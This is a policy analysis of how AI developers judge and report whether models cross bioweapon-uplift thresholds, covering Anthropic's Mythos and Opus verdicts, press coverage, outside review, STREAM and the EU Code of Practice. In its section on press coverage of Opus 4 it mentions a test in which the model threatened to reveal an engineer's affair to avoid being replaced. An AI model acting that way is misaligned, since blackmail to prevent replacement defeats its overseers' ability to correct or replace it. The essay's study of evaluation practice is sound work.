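The verdict on Mythos 5 prompted an argument that thresholds like CB-2 are biased towards negative findings, even if everyone involved is honest. A model reaches CB-2 if a team using it could go all the way from design to deployment. A developer needs evidence about that whole process to show that a model has reached the threshold, and nobody can ethically test all of it, whereas one missing or doubtful step is enough to show that the model falls short. Because every test measures only part of the process, a developer can always describe worrying results as suggestive but insufficient.

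The lists of weaknesses give this argument some support. One complaint about Mythos 5 was that it invented citations. Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but reviewers found that it sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of real papers. Anthropic added this to the disqualifying weaknesses, along with poor technical calibration, such as plans that ignored the available laboratory space. These faults may all be real and important, but any imperfect model will have some faults, and Anthropic had not said in advance which ones would disqualify a model.

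A missing step can still matter. If a weapon can't work without a step that neither the model nor the team can do, help with the other steps won't give the team a working weapon. A gap in the model's abilities is therefore more reassuring when the team can't fill it alone.

Suppose a project has eight steps and a team has a 50% chance of managing each without the model. Its chance of completing all eight is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If the model raises the chance to 80% on seven steps and doesn't help with the last, the team's overall chance becomes 0.8⁷ × 0.5, or about 10%. Success is then about 27 times as likely, though a developer could still truthfully report that the model doesn't help with one of the steps. But if the team had no chance of managing the last step, its overall chance would be zero with or without the model.

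Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 is closer to the first case. It wrote that the model could probably help expert teams develop novel bioweapons faster and "materially increase their chances of success". A well-resourced team might already have the ideas and judgment that the model lacks. The negative verdict can therefore be correct, because the model doesn't replace the specialist, even though the danger has already risen considerably.

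### Intermediate warning levels

The same critic proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would concern one bottleneck on the way to a weapon, and separate levels could cover knowledge and practical execution. Developers would set the triggers using things they can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. They would commit beforehand to the result that triggers each level and the safeguards that follow.

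Partial evidence would then count in favour of stronger safeguards. At present, a developer that sees a model remove one bottleneck can cite the remaining ones as a reason not to act. Under the proposal, it would have to act on that bottleneck or explain why not. Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels already work somewhat like this. Anthropic's expanded safeguards work similarly in practice, but the company decides on them after seeing the results.

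The obvious danger is overclaiming, and under the proposal developers still should not announce on weak evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. More levels mean more chances of a false alarm. If five triggers each had an independent 5% chance of going off for a harmless model, at least one would go off 23% of the time. Making each trigger harder to set off would reduce false alarms, but the developer would then miss more real dangers.

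Choosing what to measure is harder still. The plant-biology exercise would have set off almost any trigger based on time, since teams did in two days what graders thought would take around 70. Much of that saving probably came from faster reading and writing, which helps everyone and may not be what holds a weapons programme back. A trigger should concern a step at which real programmes fail, but developers are understandably reluctant to publish those steps. The amount of expert correction a model needs may be a better measure. Testers of Mythos 5.1 found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A falling need for correction would therefore be a fairly direct sign that specialists were becoming less necessary.

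Precautions can also get in the way of legitimate use. Anthropic said that Fable 5's first filters caught many everyday health and education questions. In August it retrained them, which cut the number of biology requests that the system passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional researchers in virology or drug development still could not use Fable 5 for their work. These problems arose without intermediate levels, from a precaution applied to a model that had officially not crossed the threshold. With intermediate levels, users would have known in advance what result would bring such limits and, with luck, what result would lift them.

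A warning level also gives a developer a verdict between "crossed" and "not crossed". In the August post, Anthropic told its customers that its assessments "show" that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. That is more alarming than "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", although both statements can be true. If Anthropic had defined a level for significant help that falls short of replacing an expert, it could have included the warning in the verdict.

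### Outside checks on the verdicts

A group of outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to cross CB-2. Their criticism concerned how much the verdict depended on a few people. Most of the case came from weaknesses that experts and non-experts had noticed while probing the model. By the reviewers' reading, fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them for chemical weapons. (These are the same reviewers who thought that Anthropic had given the model too small a budget on the RNA task.)

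No expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist, but the panel was small. If nine experts gave ratings, their unanimity would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 28% of similar experts disagreeing. The experts also have different specialities, and the model might be much stronger in a field that none of them covered. More experts would help with both problems, and the reviewers asked Anthropic to recruit them.

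The reviewers also doubted that the method would last, because expert sessions are slow and developers have less and less time to test each model before release. Automated tests are quicker, but as far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced no new ones for CB-2 since late May. The two existing tests could hardly support a negative finding on their own, since Mythos 5.1 had exceeded a benchmark for notable capability on both.

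The reviewers were most concerned that nobody outside Anthropic appeared to have checked the verdict. They thought the case for an independent check was especially strong because the evidence was subjective and Anthropic had said its confidence was reduced. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded the RNA task, and Frontier Design Group, a consultancy, ran the plant-biology exercise, but each saw only its own part, and Anthropic drew the conclusion. For automated AI research, by contrast, METR tested the model and reported findings consistent with Anthropic's assessment.

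They did not ask Anthropic to publish dangerous details. They pointed to SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report, which describes how an outside assessor could see all the non-public data behind the determination, put follow-up questions to the company and then publish its own conclusion about the risk. An assessor with that access could read the experts' comments in full, see which fields they covered and judge whether the disqualifying weaknesses would stop a capable team. SecureBio has the expertise for this, but it helped write several of the tests Anthropic uses, so it would be better placed to judge the expert sessions than the automated scores.

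## How journalists and policymakers read "cannot rule out"

Most people learn about a verdict from the news, not by reading a system card of more than 300 pages or questioning an outside assessor, and the claim has often changed by then. "We cannot rule it out" describes a company's evidence, while a headline usually describes what the model can do. Journalists who turn that statement into such a headline have to add something, and some have made the finding sound more alarming while others have made it sound more reassuring.

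### Kaplan's explanation of the Opus 4 decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained why in Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", he said, but it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

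Readers learn from the words "close enough" that the tests had found grounds for concern. In the official announcement, Anthropic wrote only that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections.

Kaplan also said the fear was that a novice terrorist "like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber, might make a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible. Someone could try to "synthesize something like COVID", Kaplan said, and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". This is consistent with being unable to rule out the danger, but it sounds much more alarming, and a journalist with room for one quotation has to choose between the two statements.

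Perrigo used both and kept most of the uncertainty. The first paragraph says that models "might be capable" of helping terrorists, although it widens the claim from Opus 4 to "today's newest AI models". Two other phrases are less exact. Perrigo writes that Anthropic is "not entirely certain" the model poses severe bioweapon risks, which suggests that the company is nearly certain, a stronger claim than Kaplan made. The headline's "triggers" suggests that the test results set off the safeguards, but Anthropic had decided on them beforehand.

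Kaplan told TIME that people did significantly better in trials with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. That is accurate, but TIME did not report that Anthropic had set a limit for this result beforehand, or that Opus 4 came in just under it.

### Four other accounts of Opus 4

*Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), an article on the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim, kept the key phrase, reporting that Anthropic could not "clearly rule out" the ability. But readers first saw the article's opening description of modern AI systems as "powerful and potentially dangerous".

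RTTNews, a financial news service, instead made the uncertainty sound reassuring. It reported that Anthropic had emphasised that Opus 4 "has not yet demonstrated a need for such strict controls". This reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had partly invited the mistake by writing in the announcement that launching early let it refine the protections "before we needed them", which implies that Opus 4 did not need them.

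Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, also described the danger as a future one. Future danger was one of Anthropic's reasons for the safeguards, but the article omits the possibility that they were already necessary. Its opening paragraph gives chemical and nuclear weapons as examples of the misuse Anthropic hoped to prevent, although the new filters at first covered only biological weapons.

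Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons* departs furthest from the source. Its headline presents AI as the maker of the weapons. The text describes a test in which Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, then states that Anthropic activated ASL-3 "in response", although the safeguards had nothing to do with blackmail. The article also repeats Kaplan's remark about COVID and describes the people the model might help as "users with no background", whereas Anthropic's threshold concerned people with basic technical training.

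Four articles are too few to show which mistake is most common. But one outlet took Anthropic's position as a reason for alarm, and another took it as a sign that the controls were unnecessary. The phrase "not yet determined" gave readers little reason to reject either interpretation, while Kaplan's "close enough that we can't rule it out" would have counted against both.

### OpenAI's biology warnings of 2025

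OpenAI issued two different kinds of warning that summer. The first, published in June, was a forecast that "upcoming AI models" would reach its High capability level in biology. OpenAI said that o3, its strongest model at the time, was still below that level. It admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" and could not definitively predict real-world misuse. It also noted that access to laboratories and materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one.

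Four outlets covered the forecast within two days: Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Fortune (2025), SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological weapons development* (2025), and Jackson's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* (2025).

| Source | How likely | Who would get help | Change from OpenAI's wording |
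|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We expect" it | Novices "with basic relevant training" | |
| Axios | "Imminent" | "Those without a background in biology" | Firmer on timing; drops the training |
| Fortune | Executives expect it "soon" | People with "little to no scientific expertise" | Firmer on timing; drops the training |
| SiliconANGLE | "Could be used" | People with "relatively little scientific knowledge" | Weaker on likelihood; roughly keeps the novices |
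| Jackson | "Might carry a higher risk" | "Bad actors" | Weaker on likelihood; headline does not mention novices |

The word "imminent" went beyond the source, since Axios itself reported that OpenAI had given no exact date. But it turned out to be fair, because OpenAI treated a model as High a month later.

The change in who gets help is more serious. A threshold for people with some relevant training covers far fewer potential attackers than one for people who know no biology, and a model has to be much better to reach the second threshold. OpenAI was also partly to blame, because it mentioned training only in a footnote and warned in the main text about "people with minimal expertise".

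Axios also noted, under the label "Reality check", that OpenAI was not necessarily predicting new types of bioweapon. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know well.

OpenAI's second warning, in July, was the verdict on ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High without "definitive evidence" that it had reached that level. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* *dangerous bioweapon development*, an article for Fortune, presents this with several degrees of confidence:

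- The headline states that the model has the ability.
- The opening says that it promises to help someone "just maybe, build a biological weapon".
- The next paragraph explains that the classification means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices.
- Further down, Boaz Barak of OpenAI says "we can't say for sure that this model can enable a novice" to cause severe harm.

A reader who finishes the article gets the right idea, but the headline and the explanation of the classification are both wrong. Barak had also called the risk "very real", which is consistent with the admission of doubt because a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe would be a real risk. But the two statements could easily lead to different headlines.

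Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) left the uncertainty out of its headline but included it in the first sentence, which said the model "might raise" the risk. It then gave "designing a virus" as an example of what a novice might do, which is closer to OpenAI's Critical level than to High. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security non-profit, was more careful. It explained the classification as a belief that "there is a risk" of meaningful help to novices, and kept the word "precautionary".

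News reports also tend to describe a high *capability* as a high *risk*. When OpenAI made a similar announcement about cybersecurity in December 2025, the two main reports were Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025). Bloomberg kept the important point that OpenAI was making an assumption for planning purposes, since a company can plan for something it considers unlikely. But both headlines use the word "risk", although OpenAI's scale measures capability. If the safeguards work, the risk from a High model can be much lower than the label suggests. OpenAI is not consistent either, since its June post refers to "high-risk launches".

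### Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic's verdicts on Mythos 5 were harder for journalists to interpret. The company treated the model as able to help with known weapons, judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel ones, and called the second judgment much less clear than before. Anthropic was blunter in its launch post than in the system card, and wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". A reader who knew that the company's policy had a formal threshold for novel weapons could easily have concluded that Mythos 5 had crossed it.

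Some coverage stayed close to the post. The Decoder reported that, according to Anthropic, the models could pose "real risks" in areas such as bioweapons research. Fortune (2026) kept the conditional, describing a fear that free access "could enable" bad actors to develop bioweapons more easily. Semafor went furthest, writing that Anthropic had said abilities in cybersecurity and biology "made Mythos too dangerous for public release". But *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives only the cybersecurity reason for the April decision to restrict Mythos Preview, the earlier model. Semafor seems to have merged the reasons for two different decisions.

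*Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, made Anthropic's assessment sound more reassuring than it was. It reported that Anthropic believes the model "cannot substitute for human expertise" in developing chemical or biological weapons. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model does not substitute for "most forms of world-class human expertise", and that replacing such experts might already be possible in a few areas. The newsletter omitted "most" and "world-class", as well as the statement that the judgment was much less clear than before. It did keep Anthropic's "difficult to say" about known weapons.

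Semafor made the model sound more dangerous than Anthropic's verdicts implied, while The Batch made it sound safer. Specialist readers were more accurate. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, kept the words "much less clear". Reviewing the later Mythos 5.1 verdict, MCNAIR wrote that Anthropic "already treats" several models as able to help with known weapons, wording that preserves the difference between a precaution and a finding.

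### How the doubt enters policy arguments

Policy writers use "could not rule out" for several purposes. The Bulletin article, which followed a meeting of more than 100 experts in California on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, says a "major industry safety report from 2026" found that several AI labs had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. The description fits the International AI Safety Report 2026, except that independent scientists, not industry, wrote that report, with government backing.

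The Bulletin keeps the "cannot rule out" wording intact and uses it as evidence that the risks of AI extend well beyond hacking. The same sentence also describes the labs acting responsibly on their doubts. It doesn't mention that a company's own policy could leave the company little choice, as Anthropic's did with Opus 4.

The number of companies that cannot rule out a capability is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. If four laboratories independently found a pathogen in a water supply, each result would strengthen the others, but four companies with inconclusive results may simply share a problem with their tests. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have both used SecureBio's virology questions, which can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in any company's strongest model.

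SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* treats the gap in knowledge as one that governments can reduce. It notes that companies often decide what outside testers examine and that nothing obliges them to act on the results. It calls for federal policy requiring independent tests of biological capabilities, building on the US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan. SecureBio is an evaluator and might get some of this work, but independent tests would help settle the question whoever ran them.

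Some politicians have read "cannot rule out" as a finding of danger. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts whose users were doing research that could contribute to biological weapons. The report was about misuse rather than capability, but Anthropic acknowledged a similar uncertainty in it. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz kept "possible" in the headline and explained that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, left out the doubt about the users' intentions.

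The progressive news site Common Dreams covered the report and quoted Greg Casar, a US representative who wants to ban superintelligent AI, as saying, "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction." The misuse report is weak evidence that anyone was building a weapon, and account bans don't show how much the model would have helped. Casar's main point is about who decides whether to block a dangerous request, so it doesn't depend on either question. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, made the same complaint about ChatGPT agent in 2025, in a line Semafor quoted about "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

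Anthropic, by contrast, told TIME that its policy had created a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build the best safety systems. On that view, a company's choice to apply safeguards while still in doubt is evidence that self-regulation can work. Perrigo noted that this argument is weaker because Anthropic judged its own compliance and faced no outside penalty for breaking its policy.

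### Warning, marketing, lobbying or empty words

Barak considers these verdicts real warnings and says the idea that models offer only what a web search would find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". Barak argued that biological weapons depend less than nuclear ones on scarce materials and more on scarce knowledge and laboratory skill, and that ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge. A sceptic can fairly reply that a company's inability to exclude something is not evidence that it exists. The warning has to rest on the results behind the verdict, and some of those, such as the Opus 4 trial, support concern.

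Others suspect advertising. *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers see in Anthropic's emphasis on safety "an effort to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology". In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether recent warnings about AI, including some about human extinction, are a ploy to raise a company's value before it goes public. Jetelina doesn't know, but guesses the truth is "somewhere in the middle of it all". "We cannot rule it out" would suit an advertiser, because it suggests that a model is powerful without making a claim anyone can disprove.

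One reply is that safeguards cost money. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had more than $2 billion in annualised revenue and competed directly with ChatGPT, and its filters risked driving customers away. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told TIME. But a narrow filter that few customers notice might be a cheap way to look powerful.

Outside confirmation is a better answer to the suspicion that a warning is marketing. In April 2026 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ asked whether the alarm over Mythos Preview's hacking skills was hype. It conceded that such a reputation could be good publicity, but also reported that some companies with early access were already finding software flaws better than before. There is no such public proof in biology, because nobody can responsibly publish a working weapon design to show that a model produced one. An independent assessor with access to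 the private results could partly make up for this. Until then, the suspicion will be hardest to dispel in biology, where the possible harm is greatest. A company's wish for publicity would not make its verdict false, though.

The warnings can also serve political aims. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios in June 2025 that the growing ability of the most powerful models showed the importance of making the worldwide build-out of AI infrastructure "really U.S.-led". Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, connects Anthropic's warnings with its calls for regulation and cites an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Amodei and Lehane may sincerely believe both the warning and the policy. The policy can be judged by whether it would reduce the danger described.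 Independent testing of biological capabilities would reduce it, but American ownership of data centres has little to do with whether a model helps a novice work with a virus.

Anthropic's use of "cannot rule out" for Opus 4 was informative, even though no test can exclude a capability with complete certainty. Anthropic wasn't using the phrase that literally, since at the same time it ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. It later described the Opus 4 step as "a precautionary decision" that followed from improving test results, so the phrase marked a change from earlier models.

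Whether "cannot rule out" is still informative depends on how often developers use it for harmless models. Suppose 20% of new models have a dangerous capability, and developers write "cannot rule out" for 95% of those. If they also write it for 30% of harmless models, the phrase raises the probability of danger from 20% to 44%. If they write it for 90% of harmless models, the probability rises only to 21%.

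These numbers are invented, but developers have moved toward the second case. In 2025, Anthropic used the phrase for one of the two models it released together. By mid-2026 it was treating its strongest models as capable by default, and it could no longer use the old tests to rule out the capability in any of them. The objection that the phrase is empty was therefore weak when Kaplan spoke to TIME and has become stronger since. A developer can answer it by naming a recent model for which it could rule out the capability and the result that led to the different conclusion.

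### An old null result read as proof of safety

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. In January 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* calls this "the most rigorous empirical study to date" and reports that 12 teams each spent 80 hours on the task.

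Twelve teams are too few to rule out even a large effect. RAND's result was reasonable evidence that the models of 2023 did not give attackers a dramatic advantage, but it did not show that they gave no advantage, and it is very weak evidence about later models.

Even in 2024, the idea that AI was only a better form of search would have been a weak reason for comfort. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sees "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting all the information in one answer and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces. A researcher quoted in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* says past attempts to make bioweapons often failed because the people involved lacked the right expertise.

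Later tests found much more than RAND had. TIME's April 2025 article covered a study in which AI models outscored virologists. The EA Crux Project puts o3 at the 94th percentile of expert virologists. The phrase "in the Lab" in TIME's headline overstates the result, since the models answered questions about laboratory problems and did no experiments. A month later, Anthropic reported the large increase in scores from its Opus 4 trial.

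For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a trial on novel chemical agents in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. It reported "significant uplift" from the model. The control group of three is even smaller than RAND's, so this positive result needs as much caution as the old negative one. The attack plans also looked plausible only on paper. Anthropic wrote that untested physics and the difficulty of scaling up production remained obstacles, and that the model could not solve either.

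## What reporting standards and laws require a negative verdict to state

Fewer readers would mistake a null result for proof of safety if developers had to publish, beside each verdict, what their tests could and could not rule out. The most specific proposal for this is a voluntary standard, STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. Developers also have legal duties under the EU's AI Act and a California law, and will have more under a New York law from January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice, one way of complying with the AI Act, requires a developer to give the regulator its reasons for releasing a model. But under all these laws, the public may see little more than the verdict and a short summary.

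### STREAM's criteria for a verdict

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's scores, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Three of its authors separately expanded an older checklist for reports on weapons-related tests, then merged their drafts and revised the result with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

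A model report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest. Half a point requires everything on a list of minimum contents, and a full point requires all or most of a longer list. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The table lists the criteria that bear most directly on verdicts.

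| Subject | What the developer states for half a point | What it adds for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-in and rule-out scores | Whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether it chose them before or after running the test |
| Elicitation | How it prompted the model, how it sampled answers, and which tools and supporting software it used | Much more detail, including limits on time and tokens |
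| Link from evidence to conclusion | Its conclusion and how this affected its decisions | How much each test contributed, and what other evidence mattered |
| Falsification conditions | Which results could have significantly changed the conclusion | Whether it registered these conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible third party |
| Forecast | How results might improve over the next three to six months | Its reasons, and roughly when a model in the same family might reach a threshold |
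| Internal disagreement | Whether any notable doubts or disagreements arose | What they were and how the company dealt with them |

A bare "does not cross the threshold" would not earn even half a point for most of these.

Several rows require a developer to state whether something is true, and STREAM rewards disclosure of either answer. A developer that chose its cut-off after seeing the score can still get the full point by admitting it, and readers can then give the result less weight. A developer whose staff all agreed must also say so, which means a developer can't leave out a dispute and let readers assume there was none.

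### The sample with a 60% cut-off

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a fictional example for each criterion. In the example for rule-out scores, a developer has registered with an outside party that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against "expert-level laboratory troubleshooting capabilities". The developer reasons that novices with an undergraduate science education score 60%, and that doing well on the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

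A score above the cut-off would be only minor evidence that the model has the capability, and would lead to further testing. The developer also admits that about 30% of the test's questions concern a narrow group of techniques that most attacks probably wouldn't use.

The sample paragraph explains what a low score rules out, why, and what a high score leaves open. It doesn't explain how to treat a score close to the cut-off. If a model scored 58% with a margin of error of five points, its true average could well be above the 60% cut-off. A careful developer would rule the capability out only if the whole interval fell below the cut-off. STREAM requires margins of error under a separate criterion.

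Readers also need the elicitation details, as another invented example shows. A model averages 47.3% with the standard set-up and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more computing resources and is scored on the best of five answers. If the 60% cut-off applied to this test, the first two scores would support a negative verdict, but the third would not. A developer that published only the first score would be reporting a true result but giving readers a poor idea of what the model could do.

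### Falsification conditions and dissent

A cut-off on one test doesn't tell readers what would have changed the overall verdict, since developers usually weigh several kinds of evidence. In STREAM's sample text on falsification, the developer gives the British and American government institutes a list before testing. It will move the model to a higher risk level if at least three of these five conditions hold:

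- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- It raises novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests find a major increase in the threat for four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stronger safeguards.

This is much harder to reinterpret later than a promise to consider the evidence as a whole. But the third condition measures safeguards, so the list would support a verdict on risk better than one on capability. The rule also counts conditions without weighing them. A model that raised novices' results by 70 points and beat the experts on every benchmark would stay at the lower level if the other three conditions were not met. A developer could avoid this by making one extreme result sufficient for the higher level.

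In the sample on disagreement, which is the most candid, three of the eight core members of a safety team dissent from the proposed risk level. One of them is more worried by the uplift trial's qualitative observations than by its figures. An outside panel votes two to one for the majority's position, and the company's leaders keep the classification but schedule the next assessment sooner. A reader would learn that the "medium risk" rating was disputed and what the dispute was about.

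### Three reports compared with the standard

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from that spring with STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were more detailed than most reports of the time. The companies wrote them before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows how far normal practice was from the standard, not whether anyone broke it.

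Two analysts independently graded most of the chemical and biological benchmarks in each report and recorded their reasons. Only one analyst did the first grading of the Gemini report, for lack of time. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, a few by majority vote, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The three had also helped write STREAM, so they were well placed to apply it but less well placed to notice an unreasonable criterion.

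On their best-reported tests, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of the 19 applicable criteria and the Claude report 11 of 23. OpenAI's report varied by test, with 11 of 20 for questions on faulty laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for long questions about making a biological threat.

Combining the best practice from all three reports gave a better result, fully satisfying eight of the 23 criteria in the overall tally and at least partly satisfying 16. The companies could therefore have improved their reports a good deal by copying one another. For example, on virology troubleshooting, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. A reader needs both to judge whether a model really differs from the experts.

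Human scores could also change how a result looked. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on its six tests. When Reed and colleagues added results for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one test. This doesn't show that Google's negative verdict was wrong, but Google needed to explain how the verdict fitted with such results, and few readers would have known that without the human scores.

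None of the reports satisfied the remaining seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues discuss three of these:

- **Example questions.** Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. One question with the dangerous details blacked out would have helped.
- **Full details of elicitation.** The reports gave some basic information, but not enough to judge whether better prompts or tools would have raised the scores.
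- **Falsification conditions.** None of the companies stated concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

Anthropic came closest on the last point because it published thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how results on different tests would combine. OpenAI's framework refers to "indicative thresholds" that the company sets in advance for internal use. Reed and colleagues suggest sharing these more publicly.

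Reed and colleagues accept that holistic judgment can be justified. They propose that developers publish an *indicative* set of results that would signal a much higher risk, and remain free to revise it openly. This seems a fair answer to a developer who might object that a fixed rule would force it into a bad decision when unexpected evidence turned up. A company could depart from its list with good reason, but it would have to explain why.

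The comparison covers only three reports from one season, so it is a poor guide to current practice. Reed and colleagues themselves thought reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 did give such a condition for its virology trial, but it did not explain how Anthropic would have combined the two trials and the specialists' opinions if they had disagreed.

### What STREAM does not cover

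McCaslin and colleagues note that a report can comply with STREAM even if the tests or the risk assessment are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders enough information to discover this. A developer can therefore get a perfect score and still reach a bad verdict, so the score is not evidence that a model is safe.

The standard also applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues say it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields but would not be sufficient for uplift trials or expert red-teaming. This has become a serious gap, because Anthropic's recent verdicts on biological weapons have depended mainly on trials and expert judgment.

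An appendix offers provisional advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. Developers should explain how they chose the task, whether they consulted experts and what the trial couldn't test. A study lasting days may not show what a novice could learn over months, and a harmless organism may be an imperfect substitute for a dangerous one. Several interviewees considered paper-only tasks "highly dubious" substitutes for a real attack. Participants in the trials behind Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 wrote plans and protocols, so this advice would have applied to both.

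Some of the information that outsiders need could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer withhold it without losing points if the developer gives it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms the relevant facts in the report. Readers then trust the independent party instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if that party saw enough and could speak freely. An attestation that testers "followed good practice" is less useful than one that states which results the independent party saw and whether those results support the verdict.

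McCaslin and colleagues called their text version 1 and expected to revise it. No second version appears to have followed, and it's unclear whether any developer has formally adopted the standard.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose risks include large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers these models. The drafters expected that part to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

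Developers don't have to sign the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can show they comply with the Act in other ways. If they sign, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code.

A developer that follows the Code must send a model report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, by the time it releases a model. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". It must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification "would no longer hold" and explain how the developer decided to go ahead.

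The developer has to explain why the risk is acceptable, so a bare "does not meet the threshold" would clearly not be enough. The absence of a capability is only one possible reason. The AI Office may let a developer acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 working days late, but the developer must still send an interim version without delay, and the justification is one of the few parts it has to include.

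Under STREAM's falsification criterion, a developer must state which test results would have changed its conclusion. For Opus 4.6, one such result might be an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the virology trial. Under the Code, a developer must state which later events would undermine the conclusion, such as, perhaps, the arrival of new supporting software that greatly improved the model's work in biology. A developer could meet either requirement without meeting the other, but a good verdict needs both.

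The Code deals with uncertainty mainly through a safety margin. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for later improvements in the model, weak elicitation, failed safeguards and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The last item means that a company whose earlier negative verdicts proved wrong should leave a larger margin in the next one. The developer must describe its margin in the report, which would have been useful for Google's "CCL not reached" and for Anthropic's statement that Opus 4 was "sufficiently close" to a limit it had not exceeded. But the Code sets no minimum margin and doesn't require developers to report disagreement among their staff.

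It also requires risk levels to be "measurable" and, for the main categories of risk, based on what a model can do. Thresholds that use words such as "significantly" fit this requirement poorly unless the developer also states how it would measure whether the help is significant.

Several other provisions concern evidence that earlier verdicts lacked:

- Developers must describe how they elicited the model's abilities, and must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about.
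- They must provide at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A random sample is harder to select favourably than STREAM's single example.
- Testing teams, including independent outside ones, need adequate time. For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate.

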